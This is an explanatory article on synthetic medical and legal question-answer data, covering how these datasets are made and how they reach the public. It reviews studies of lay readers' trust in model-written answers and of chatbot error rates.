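# Synthetic medical and legal question-answer data: the risk of being taken for professional advice, and the safeguards

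## What are synthetic question-answer data, and how do they reach people who want advice?

A synthetic question-answer pair is a question with an answer written by a language model, which may have written the question too. Developers generate these pairs in very large numbers, on subjects including medicine, law and finance. They use them to train and test language models, and to fill the text collections that other AI systems search. Many pairs resemble a consultation, in which someone describes a symptom or a dispute and the reply recommends what to do in the style of a doctor or lawyer. Doctors and lawyers usually check only a small part of these replies, but a person with a real symptom or dispute may still find one, or a chatbot answer derived from one, and act on it.

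Researchers often use the word "synthetic" more broadly. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (2025) divides clinical dialogue data into unaltered real exchanges, real exchanges altered by a person or a machine (to hide names, for instance), and wholly new text written by either. A staged consultation between a doctor and a volunteer is synthetic under that typology, but it yields no synthetic pairs under the definition above, because people spoke both parts. *ChatMed-Dataset* does meet the definition, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote its 110,113 replies to real questions from patients on Chinese online consultation sites.

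### Why developers make them

The most obvious reason to make synthetic question-answer data is that real data are scarce. Developers usually turn a general language model into a medical one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen dataset, and this requires many questions with good answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe expert-annotated medical data as scarce, expensive and slow to assemble, and further limited by privacy rules. Privacy most restricts access to conversations between patients and clinicians, which are harder to obtain than most clinical text. Synthetic conversations avoid this problem, at least in principle, because the patients are invented.

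Synthetic data can also save experts labour. Nazar (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, compares three ways of building a training set: experts write everything, a model writes everything, or experts write a small seed set that a model expands. Nazar considers the first thorough and reliable but laborious, and wants people to check the output of the other two. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) illustrate the saving in *MeditronFO*, an openly documented method for building medical models. They released about 340,000 synthetic pairs. Four clinicians helped to write the prompts (the instructions given to the generating model), and one clinician audited 60 items of an earlier version.

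Generating question-answer pairs can also let developers publish material that they otherwise could not. The MeditronFO team does not share the clinical guidelines it used, because many of the guidelines' licences forbid it, but it did release the pairs that a model wrote from them.

### Expanding a few examples

One of the two main methods starts from a small set of existing questions. For *AlpaCare* (2023), an early medical model, clinicians wrote a seed set of tasks (167, according to Nazar) that varied in topic, viewpoint, type and difficulty. The developers gave GPT-4 these tasks as examples and had it write similar ones. They then removed duplicates and had ChatGPT answer the rest. This produced about 52,000 tasks with responses, more than 300 for each clinician-written task.

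Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues use a newer version of the idea. Their program repeatedly draws five random examples from a pool of medical questions and puts them in a prompt. Each time, gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, writes one new question with an answer. The developers instruct the model to act as a physician and medical educator and write a question that "would be unconditionally approved by a medical review board", though the pipeline includes no such board. The same model then answers each multiple-choice question eight times, and the developers discard the question if none of these answers matches the original. They don't run this check on open-ended questions, which have no answer key.

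The model draws every medical fact in the new pair from its training, except any it takes from the five examples. Li and colleagues call this the self-derived approach. They consider the lack of an outside source an unacceptable risk in clinical work, because a model can produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

### Generating from a source text

In grounded generation, the developer gives the model a source passage and has it write questions that the passage can answer, along with their answers, so the facts come from outside the model. MIRIAD, a collection of several million medical question-answer pairs, uses published research papers as its sources. Other developers use guidelines or statutes.

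To build their guideline set, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 14,192 documents, one at a time, and asked for ten multiple-choice cases from each. Every case had to present a realistic patient, and the wrong options had to reflect common clinical errors. The team calls the documents clinical practice guidelines and ranks them as the highest-quality source of medical knowledge. About half of them, 7,216, come from the website Drugs.com, and 1,656 come from the next largest source, the British guideline body NICE. The prompt requires the model to use only the document and to explain its answer "without mentioning the guideline", so readers can't tell from the answer what text it is based on.

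Developers of legal question-answer pairs tend to want the answers to cite their source. *LegalMidm* (2026), which concerns a Korean legal model, uses instructions that call for questions that sound natural from someone who has never seen the document, and answers that cite the relevant provision. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a similar method for German law. Its prompt contains one article of a statute and tells the model to act as a qualified German lawyer. The model is to write up to five client questions that don't name the law, each with a lawyer's response that does, and to write fewer than five if it would otherwise have to make something up. Such citations make an answer easier to check, but they also make it look more like a letter from a law firm.

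*Autodata* (2026) moves further from the source. One model reads a legal document and extracts a principle that could apply to other facts. A second model invents a client to whom the principle would apply, then writes a question in that client's voice and a marking scheme. A third stage judges the result. The document supports the principle, but because the client is invented, no passage in the document can confirm that the principle applies to the client's case.

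Li and colleagues also object that grounded generation needs large, well-ordered collections of documents, which clinical settings often lack, and that it encourages models to memorise text instead of learning to combine facts. Their own method falls between seed expansion and grounded generation. It starts from Medical Subject Headings, a standard vocabulary of medical concepts, and gives the model either one concept with its definition or several concepts to connect. If a question about aspirin for chronic pain brings up gastric ulcer, that concept becomes the starting point of a later question. A small model trained on these pairs averaged 68% on five medical question sets, compared with 64% for the best rival set from seed expansion and 50% for the best from documents. The comparison with documents is lopsided because the only documents used were the vocabulary's own short definitions.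 Real guidelines or papers might have done much better.

### Information and advice

Professional advice is a recommendation tailored to one person's situation by someone qualified to give it and accountable for it. General information is not tailored in this way, and often no one is accountable for it.

In one of Nazar's sample records, the answer explains that high blood pressure makes the heart work harder and that less salt, a better diet and regular exercise help to lower it. This is true for most people with the condition and is not tailored to a particular person. Another record concerns a 55-year-old man who had a heart attack three years ago, takes two kinds of heart medicine, smokes and sits at a desk all day. The answer sets out what he should change, which would be medical advice if it came from a doctor who had examined him.

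A legal example comes from *Autodata*. Under US law, an uncorroborated anonymous emergency call does not by itself justify a "Terry stop", a brief police stop on suspicion. Stating that rule is giving information, but telling a particular defendant that the stop was unlawful, and that the defence should ask the court to exclude what the officer found, is giving advice. That advice depends on what the caller reported, what the officer saw on arrival and which court will hear the case, and a lawyer who gets it wrong may be held responsible.

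An answer can be accurate without being professional advice. The Australian law firm Allens tested chatbots on questions of Australian law and warned readers not to rely on any of the answers, even those it had marked favourably. It described them all as general information.

The record of the 55-year-old also shows how a question-answer pair comes to look like advice. It is a teaching example, but it has the three-part form that developers commonly use for training data.

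| Part of the record | Content, abridged |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A patient with high blood pressure and a history of heart disease wants to know which lifestyle changes would help. The reply should be "clear and concise evidence-based advice". |
| Input | Man, 55, heart attack three years ago, on beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors, overweight, raised cholesterol, desk job, smoker |
| Output | Stop smoking, eat a Mediterranean-style diet, take 30 minutes of moderate exercise a day, work on body weight |

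The instruction contains the word "advice", and some public medical sets also open with a role, such as "You are a professional doctor". The output is a list of direct recommendations with no author or date, so a reader cannot tell who is responsible for it or whether medical opinion has since changed. It also omits any circumstance that would change the recommendations. The instruction also fits someone whose heart attack was three weeks ago, but the input describes a patient with a different time since the heart attack, which is the detail that matters most for exercise. If a website or program displays only the question and the output, readers won't see that detail.

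Developers deliberately make synthetic question-answer data sound professional. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications*, say that medical models should be "doctor-like, patient-friendly, and professional", and that their training data should be too. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), researchers used the model DeepSeek-R1 to turn guidelines into full consultations for testing other models. Their criteria for an acceptable conversation included empathy, rapport and clinical realism. These requirements are sensible for training and test material, but they remove most of the surface differences that might have helped a lay reader tell it apart from professional advice.

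### Three routes to a reader

The shortest route is reading the generated text directly, unaltered. Developers often publish their question-answer pairs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where anyone can read them in a browser. Search engines can lead people there, and other sites can copy the pairs into ordinary question-and-answer pages. Each dataset's origin, licence and intended use are stated on a separate page, the dataset card, which is not copied with individual rows. This route probably reaches the fewest people, since most of those who browse datasets are looking for training material.

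Synthetic question-answer pairs can reach many more people through fine-tuning. The training program takes each question and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the paired answer becomes more probable. The model can then answer new questions in the style it has learned, without access to the pairs. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on about two million samples. Roughly 925,000 were real medical items from public datasets. Another 225,000 from the same datasets were written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and the team generated 420,000 more. Someone who asks the finished model a question cannot tell which of these samples shaped the answer.

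Training on such data has mixed effects. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six models on their corpus, which combines the synthetic pairs with existing medical questions. All six scored higher than before on HealthBench, a test that uses physicians' criteria to grade open-ended health answers. Part of the gain came from longer answers. Some of the largest improvements, 20 to 25 points, were in directing people to emergency care. However, four of the six models scored 18 to 31 points lower on a test of following instructions, which could matter to a company that relies on instructions to keep its chatbot within limits. The team does not intend the models for clinical use, but anyone can download them.

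The third route is retrieval, in which a system searches a store of text for the closest matches to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt so that the answer can draw on them. Question-answer pairs suit this well because a stored question often resembles the user's more closely than a textbook page does. The model receives the pair word for word. An operator who discovers a bad pair can delete it, which keeps it out of the next reply, whereas removing its influence from a fine-tuned model generally takes more training. The user sees the finished reply, perhaps with a reference, and may never learn that another model wrote the passage it drew on.

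The routes also join up. A fine-tuned model can use retrieval, and its replies can end up in somebody's next dataset.

### Where the safeguards act

Dataset makers apply some safeguards before release, so these affect all three routes. Other safeguards need a running system, so they have no effect on someone who reads the question-answer pairs directly.

| Safeguard | What it is | Where it acts |
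|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A model declines to answer and gives no substantive information | While a model generates the pairs; later, when a user questions a fine-tuned or retrieval-based system |
| Safety filter | A separate program blocks or removes requests or answers in listed categories of harm | On the dataset before release; on requests and replies in a running system |
| Accuracy check | An automated test of whether an answer is true, relevant or supported by its source | Before release; an operator can repeat it on retrieved pairs or finished replies |
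| Expert review | Qualified clinicians or lawyers check pairs or answers | Before release; before the launch of a fine-tuned model or a retrieval system |
| Disclaimer | A statement that the text is not professional advice, or that its author is not a professional | In the answer itself, on the dataset card or on a chatbot's screen |
| Referral | A recommendation to see a professional, with or without a disclaimer | In the answer itself, from which a fine-tuned model can learn the habit |
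| Research-only terms | Licence clauses or statements that limit a release to research and exclude clinical, legal or commercial use | When someone obtains the data or model and decides what to build |
| Behavioural-use licence | A licence that permits reuse but forbids listed uses, such as giving medical advice | At the same decision, and again when the product goes into use |

Many accuracy checks rely on a model judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Recall and precision measure how well a filter or check sorts its material. Recall is the share of bad items that it finds, and precision is the share of the items it removes that are bad. Reusing data and models also carries a risk of licence drift, the loss or replacement of the original licence terms.

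## Why do people take a generated answer for a professional's?

Synthetic answers that sound professional often reach readers with no sign of who wrote them. Researchers usually study how lay people respond by showing them a question with an answer from a professional or a model, then asking how much they trust it. Readers may believe that a professional wrote a model's answer (mistaken authorship) or trust an answer more than its accuracy warrants (excess trust). Experiments suggest that both errors are common, and that naming the true author reduces trust only a little.

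### Telling a model from a doctor

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with about 100 people each. *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The team took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these votes, the team classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. It then selected 30 answers from each class and 30 doctors' replies, and each participant read ten of these 90 texts, chosen at random.

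In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each text. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' replies, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their correct ones.

A different group rated the texts without knowing who had written them. All the ratings below except the first are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

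| Participants' rating | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' replies for validity, trust and completeness, and the low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors' replies. Participants were about equally ready to follow all three kinds of text. Shekar and colleagues warn that bad answers may lead people to seek care they don't need, but the differences in the last row are too small to support this.

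A poor answer can be hard to spot. In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's reply was that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed". The reply is clear and sounds suitably cautious, and a reader would need to know some medicine to find fault with it.

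Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been better than their grade, in which case the participants' trust was less misplaced than it appears. An answer was classed as low-accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or worse, so the class could include answers that none of them had called wrong. The physicians also knew that they were grading AI text, which seems to have lowered their grades. Three of them later graded the doctors' replies as well, and rated the AI answers significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who graded both kinds of text without knowing the source, found no significant difference.

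*Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (2026) suggests that medical training does little to help people recognise a model's writing. In its randomised double-blind trial of 243 medical professionals and 276 relatives of young patients, 32.5% of professionals and 31.9% of relatives identified the source of their text correctly. Of the 344 people who read material that a model had generated or simplified, only 7.3% identified it as a model's work. Of the 175 who read material by published experts, 80.6% identified it correctly, but this probably reflects little skill, since nearly everyone named a human author whichever text they had read.

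### Preferring a model to a lawyer

People are slightly better at recognising legal advice written by a model, but they still favour the model's advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. The researchers wrote 18 short cases on UK traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-4o and a lawyer specialising in the relevant field answered each case. Participants read nine answers by the model and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

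In the first experiment, 50 participants who did not know who had written each answer rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The team repeated this part with 78 new people and found a smaller gap in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 people in the first experiment saw the true author named above each answer. They rated the model's advice 7.42 on average and the lawyers' 7.30, which is not a significant difference. The gap narrowed mainly because this group rated the lawyers higher than the first group did, so naming the model as author did not noticeably lower its ratings.

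In the last experiment, 110 other participants rated how likely each answer was to have come from a lawyer. Their average score was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a lawyer's answer and a generated one, they would correctly pick the lawyer's about 59% of the time.

Three of the model's 18 answers originally opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". Schneiders and colleagues removed these openings before asking people to identify the author, but left them in for the experiments on willingness to act. Some participants in those experiments may therefore have trusted the answers because the wording presented the writer as a lawyer.

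The team did not check whether the advice was correct, so the higher ratings don't prove that people trusted GPT-4o too much. If its advice was better, people were right to prefer it. In at least one published example, though, a client who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence that the law allows. A council had told the client that a planned metal fence needed permission and had to be plain timber instead. GPT-4o cited two planning statutes and recommended complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material except in places such as conservation areas.

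### Mistaken authorship and excess trust

The medical readers could not identify the model's text and the legal readers sometimes could, yet both groups rated it at least as highly as the professional's. Mistaking the author therefore can't fully explain their trust. The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different models, subjects and questions. A better test would vary the real author and the stated author separately, so some people would read a model's answer under a doctor's name and others a doctor's answer under an AI label.

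*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used this design with 1,454 people in the United States. Each person read one of 65 patients' questions from Reddit and one reply, either from a physician on the forum or from ChatGPT, and rated the reply as if they were the patient. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 142 people each read six health questions with answers from either certified professionals or GPT-4. Half the answers were labelled as human and half as AI. Both teams measured trust from 1 to 5 but asked different questions, so the figures below are comparable only within a column.

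| Real author | Stated author | Trust, Ruben and colleagues | Trust, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Professional | 3.94 | 4.07 |
| Model | AI | 3.58 | 3.87 |
| Professional | Professional | 3.12 | 4.01 |
| Professional | AI | 2.76 | 3.76 |

In the Reddit experiment, a physician's name raised trust in a reply by 0.36 regardless of who had written it, while ChatGPT's text raised trust by 0.82 regardless of the label. The two effects add up, so readers trusted ChatGPT's replies more than physicians' replies even when both were correctly labelled.

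The text made much less difference in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, about 0.08 on average, while the label made a difference of 0.22. The quality of the human answers probably explains much of this contrast. Sun and colleagues took their professional answers from a curated dataset and had GPT-4 match the length of each one. Ruben and colleagues used replies that physicians had written anonymously for strangers on a forum, and caution that doctors may write quite differently to their own patients. A model's advantage over hurried volunteers may not extend to professionals in general.

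In both experiments, participants trusted an answer most when a model had written it and the label named a professional. A website can easily create this combination by copying a synthetic answer from a dataset and showing it under a doctor's name, or beside answers that doctors wrote.

The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. An honest label can correct a reader's mistake about who wrote an answer, but it doesn't help the reader tell a sound answer from an unsound one. Reducing excess trust requires better answers or a way for readers to check them. Neither team measured the accuracy of what its participants read, so these results can't show how much of the trust was excessive. Of these experiments, only those by Shekar and colleagues compare lay readers' trust in an answer with a professional's judgement of its accuracy.

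### How an AI label changes trust

When researchers give people identical text under different labels, the AI label usually lowers trust. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,502 American adults, conducted in July 2025. Participants read advice on eating eggs with high cholesterol, on chest discomfort and on freezing eggs to preserve fertility, attributed to a registered nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. In the cholesterol and chest scenarios, they rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. They were also more inclined to say that the patient should take the human nurse's advice, by about 0.15 on a four-point scale. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not improve its ratings on average.

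*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar result with 1,050 readers, who rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathic, though no harder to understand, when they believed an AI had written it. A label naming both a human and an AI lowered ratings as much as one naming only the AI. The effect extends beyond health facts to emotional support. A review, *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, cites nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found the same AI-written replies more supportive when they believed a person had written them.

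The penalty for an AI label is fairly small, and some experiments find little or none. When Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI, the labels had little effect on most ratings. The doctor label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones, perhaps because readers noticed something wrong with them. As described above, truthful labels did not lower people's willingness to act on GPT-4o's legal advice either.

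Distrust of AI also varies between people. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism, which combines doubt about the value of doctors with confidence in managing one's own health. More sceptical participants tended to rate the human nurse as less trustworthy and the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation with the AI nurse's competence was weak (0.18). An AI label might therefore reassure some of the people least likely to check an answer with a doctor.

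Labels probably work less well in ordinary use than in these experiments. Landrum's and Ruben's teams both removed anyone who failed to identify the stated source, so their results describe readers who noticed and remembered the label. Many readers of a website would do neither.

Publishers also have a commercial reason not to label answers as AI-generated. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if they learned that the doctor used AI, even for administrative work. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 out of 5 to 3.32 for administrative use and 3.15 for use in treatment. A clinic that discloses AI-written answers could expect to lose some patients to one that doesn't.

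### Which features carry authority

It is harder to say what makes the text itself convincing. Researchers have often changed the stated author while keeping the words the same, but few have changed one feature of the wording at a time. A typical comparison is between a model's answer and a professional's, which differ in many ways at once.

A generated answer doesn't seem to have to be longer than a professional's to be taken for one. GPT-3's medical answers were no longer than the doctors' replies, with each kind of text averaging about 40 to 47 words. People preferred GPT-4o's legal answers, which averaged 124 words, to the lawyers', which averaged 170. Length may still help in other cases. In an earlier comparison of replies to 195 online health questions, healthcare professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations, and its replies were much longer than the physicians'.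 However, that comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of the replies' content.

The evidence on professional vocabulary is mixed. GPT-4o's legal advice scored 72 on Lix, a measure of reading difficulty based on long words and long sentences, while the lawyers' advice scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but this is untested, and they propose testing it with texts of equal difficulty. This explanation doesn't fit the medical results well. In the study by Ruben and colleagues, trained assistants who didn't know who had written each reply found the same amount of jargon in ChatGPT's replies as in the physicians'.

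Some indirect evidence suggests that fluent writing helps generated answers pass for a professional's. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' replies, although the two did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. The formula is based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so it does not account for the spelling mistakes and muddled order in the doctors' replies. One reply about taping fingers misspelled "circulation" and ran several instructions together. Readers may have rated such replies lower because of their presentation, regardless of the quality of the medical advice.

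These experiments don't test whether a confident tone leads people to take a generated answer for a professional's, though that is a popular explanation. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers hedge because they can lose their reputation or licence, or face a negligence claim, while models often sound surer than they should. To test this explanation, researchers would have to present the same advice in confident and hesitant versions. They would also have to separate sounding confident from telling people what to do, since the assistants who coded the Reddit replies found ChatGPT slightly less directive than the physicians.

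The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's averaged 1.11. ChatGPT's replies were also better structured, responded more closely to what the patient had written and gave more encouragement to follow up. Ruben and colleagues found that ChatGPT's warmer, less hurried replies received higher ratings for empathy. This is a correlation, and it concerns empathy, though ratings of trust followed the same overall pattern. An unhurried reply from a doctor is a sign that the doctor has spent time on the case. A model can write one in seconds, so readers learn little from its unhurried tone about whether the answer is right.

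The clearest experimental evidence is that people find advice more credible when it matches what they already believe. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants advice that fitted common expectations and others accurate advice that went against them. In the chest discomfort scenario, for example, the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. People rated the expected advice at 3.46 for credibility and the unexpected advice at 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources. The gap between expected and unexpected advice was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for diet. A false answer that agrees with popular belief would presumably also seem more credible, although the team did not set out to test false advice.

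### Newer models and real decisions

Most of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings on GPT-3 also apply to later models, which can also state falsehoods persuasively. Later models' answers are probably at least as hard to tell from a professional's, but they also contain fewer mistakes, so the same level of trust would be misplaced less often.

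More recent evidence suggests that the gap in perceived quality has lasted. In a 2026 study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to health questions from Reddit in ten areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings in nine areas and GPT-5 in seven, while replies tagged as coming from physicians received at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine. Recognising uncertainty was one of the areas where GPT-5 did not exceed 90%. Both models date from 2025 and have successors. The ratings measure the quality of the answers, so they don't show how readily a lay person would believe a wrong one.

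A more basic weakness is that nearly all the experiments measure what people say they would do. Most participants were paid volunteers imagining someone else's illness or dispute, and they usually read a single answer without being able to ask a follow-up question. Someone in pain might be more careful, or more desperate for an answer. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues said they were fairly likely to look for more information after reading an answer, with averages between 3.65 and 3.94 out of 5. If people really did so, they would catch some of the errors.

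Accounts from people with real legal problems are less encouraging. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines how Reddit users check legal advice from AI before they act on it. Most reported no checking, though a minority compared answers from several models or asked other users to assess the advice. Some may have checked without mentioning it, and people who post about their disputes on Reddit may not be typical. According to the paper, the advice's credibility comes from "the form of the guidance, not from checks upon it". The paper also notes that a chatbot can help people cope with distress and persist with a legal problem, and that the trust this creates may make them less likely to question bad advice.

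## How often would following a generated answer do harm?

A generated answer harms the person who acts on it only if it is wrong in a way that matters to them. In a 2025 study, doctors judged 5% to 13.5% of chatbots' answers to common health questions unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Later studies report failure rates from about 3% to more than 80%. The rates vary mainly because the studies use different questions and definitions of failure. Almost all of these studies test live chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to synthetic datasets, whose answers often come from older models and stay the same after release.

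### Doctors' verdicts on 888 answers

For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues assembled 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" All ask for advice about diagnosis or treatment in internal medicine, women's health or paediatrics. In late 2024 the team put each question, with no added instructions, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Fifteen doctors divided up the questions, and one doctor graded all four answers to each question without knowing which chatbot had written them.

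The doctors accepted an answer if it was as good as a written reply from a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty. They marked the rest as problematic and tagged the reasons:

- unsafe, meaning that it could harm a patient who acted on it
- false, outdated or otherwise problematic content
- a missing fact or piece of advice
- failure to ask a critical question about the patient
- poor writing

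Claude had the lowest share of problematic answers, at 21.6%, followed by Gemini (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama (43.2%). The doctors tagged 5.0% of Claude's answers as unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's.

One recurring error was advice to give babies water, which can kill them. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby, which might give the baby an infection that is often fatal at that age. When a parent asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o recommended staying calm, calling the paediatrician and watching for symptoms. It did not check that the object was a penny, although a button battery would need emergency removal.

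The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. Poor writing was the least common, so readers would have had little warning from the prose that an answer was problematic. Comparing chatbots might have helped them more, because the four mostly failed on different questions and all gave problematic answers to the same question only nine times. The minority of Reddit users who compare several models' legal advice may catch some errors this way.

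Only one person graded each answer, and no doctor graded another doctor's answers. The unsafe tag also records what could happen to some patient, which may be far from the most likely result. Advising a constipated ten-year-old to drink water is harmless.

### Why later studies disagree

The failure rate in a study depends strongly on which questions the researchers choose. In an audit for *BMJ Open*, researchers judged half of 250 answers from five chatbots problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They chose subjects prone to misinformation and designed the prompts to push chatbots towards bad advice. One question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, Cha reports in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*. The researchers accept that this approach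 may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which most resemble a request for advice, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

Real conversations avoid this bias. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 15,555 health conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 21% to 26% of these conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. The rate was 8% to 12% for general health information but 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition. Requests for advice therefore seem to carry several times the risk of requests for information. No clinician checked the ratings, but one of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each.

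Scoring rules can affect results as much as the questions do. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, presented in stages. Many of the models failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses, and Cha's article reports that they "got it wrong 80 per cent of the time". But a model passed one of these questions only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one, so missing one diagnosis counted the same as missing them all. Across all stages, overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The team also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered their scores.

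In the most widely reported result of 2026, OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). That figure comes from 64 answers to variants of only four case descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the tool made no such error.

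Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four descriptions to six other models. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, which required one of four letters, and 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words. In every free-text failure, the model advised same-day care, which was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "now". With another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models chose the emergency letter in at most 24% of trials but recommended emergency care every time when they could write freely. Because the measured rate depends so much on the answer format, it is a poor guide to how many real patients would arrive too late.

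Expert disagreement adds further uncertainty. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, wrote 40 fictional cases in Turkish and asked three orthodontists whether each patient should have clear aligners, fixed braces, either, an examination first or a specialist assessment. They then put the cases to four chatbots in May 2026. All three experts agreed on only 17 cases, so the researchers also scored the chatbots a second way, replacing the majority's choice with the dissenting expert's in the other 23.

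| Chatbot | Matched the expert majority | Matched with the dissenters' choices | Safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 82.5% | 57.5% | 15.0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 5) | 67.5% | 52.5% | 20.0% |
| Copilot | 42.5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 62.5% |

The differences in matching are no longer statistically significant in the third column. The safety column shows a clearer problem. In the 19 cases where the experts wanted an examination or specialist assessment before any choice of appliance, Copilot skipped that step in 17, Gemini in 16 and ChatGPT in two. A "safety concern" here usually means a premature recommendation about braces, so these rates aren't comparable with the rates for unsafe advice about infants.

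### Severe errors, and how doctors compare

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured severity more carefully. Its benchmark uses 100 cases based on real written consultations, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the harm that taking or omitting each one would cause. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors who rated that action agreed. In tests that ran into 2026, models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

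More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a critical test. The automated grader may have inflated that share, because it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and found a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. For a patient who would otherwise get no care, an imperfect answer could be an improvement, at least on cases like these.

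An error rate is also hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison, and doctors make many errors on such tests. Wu and colleagues had 101 general physicians write plans for the same cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below plans from leading models alone, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions from the model.

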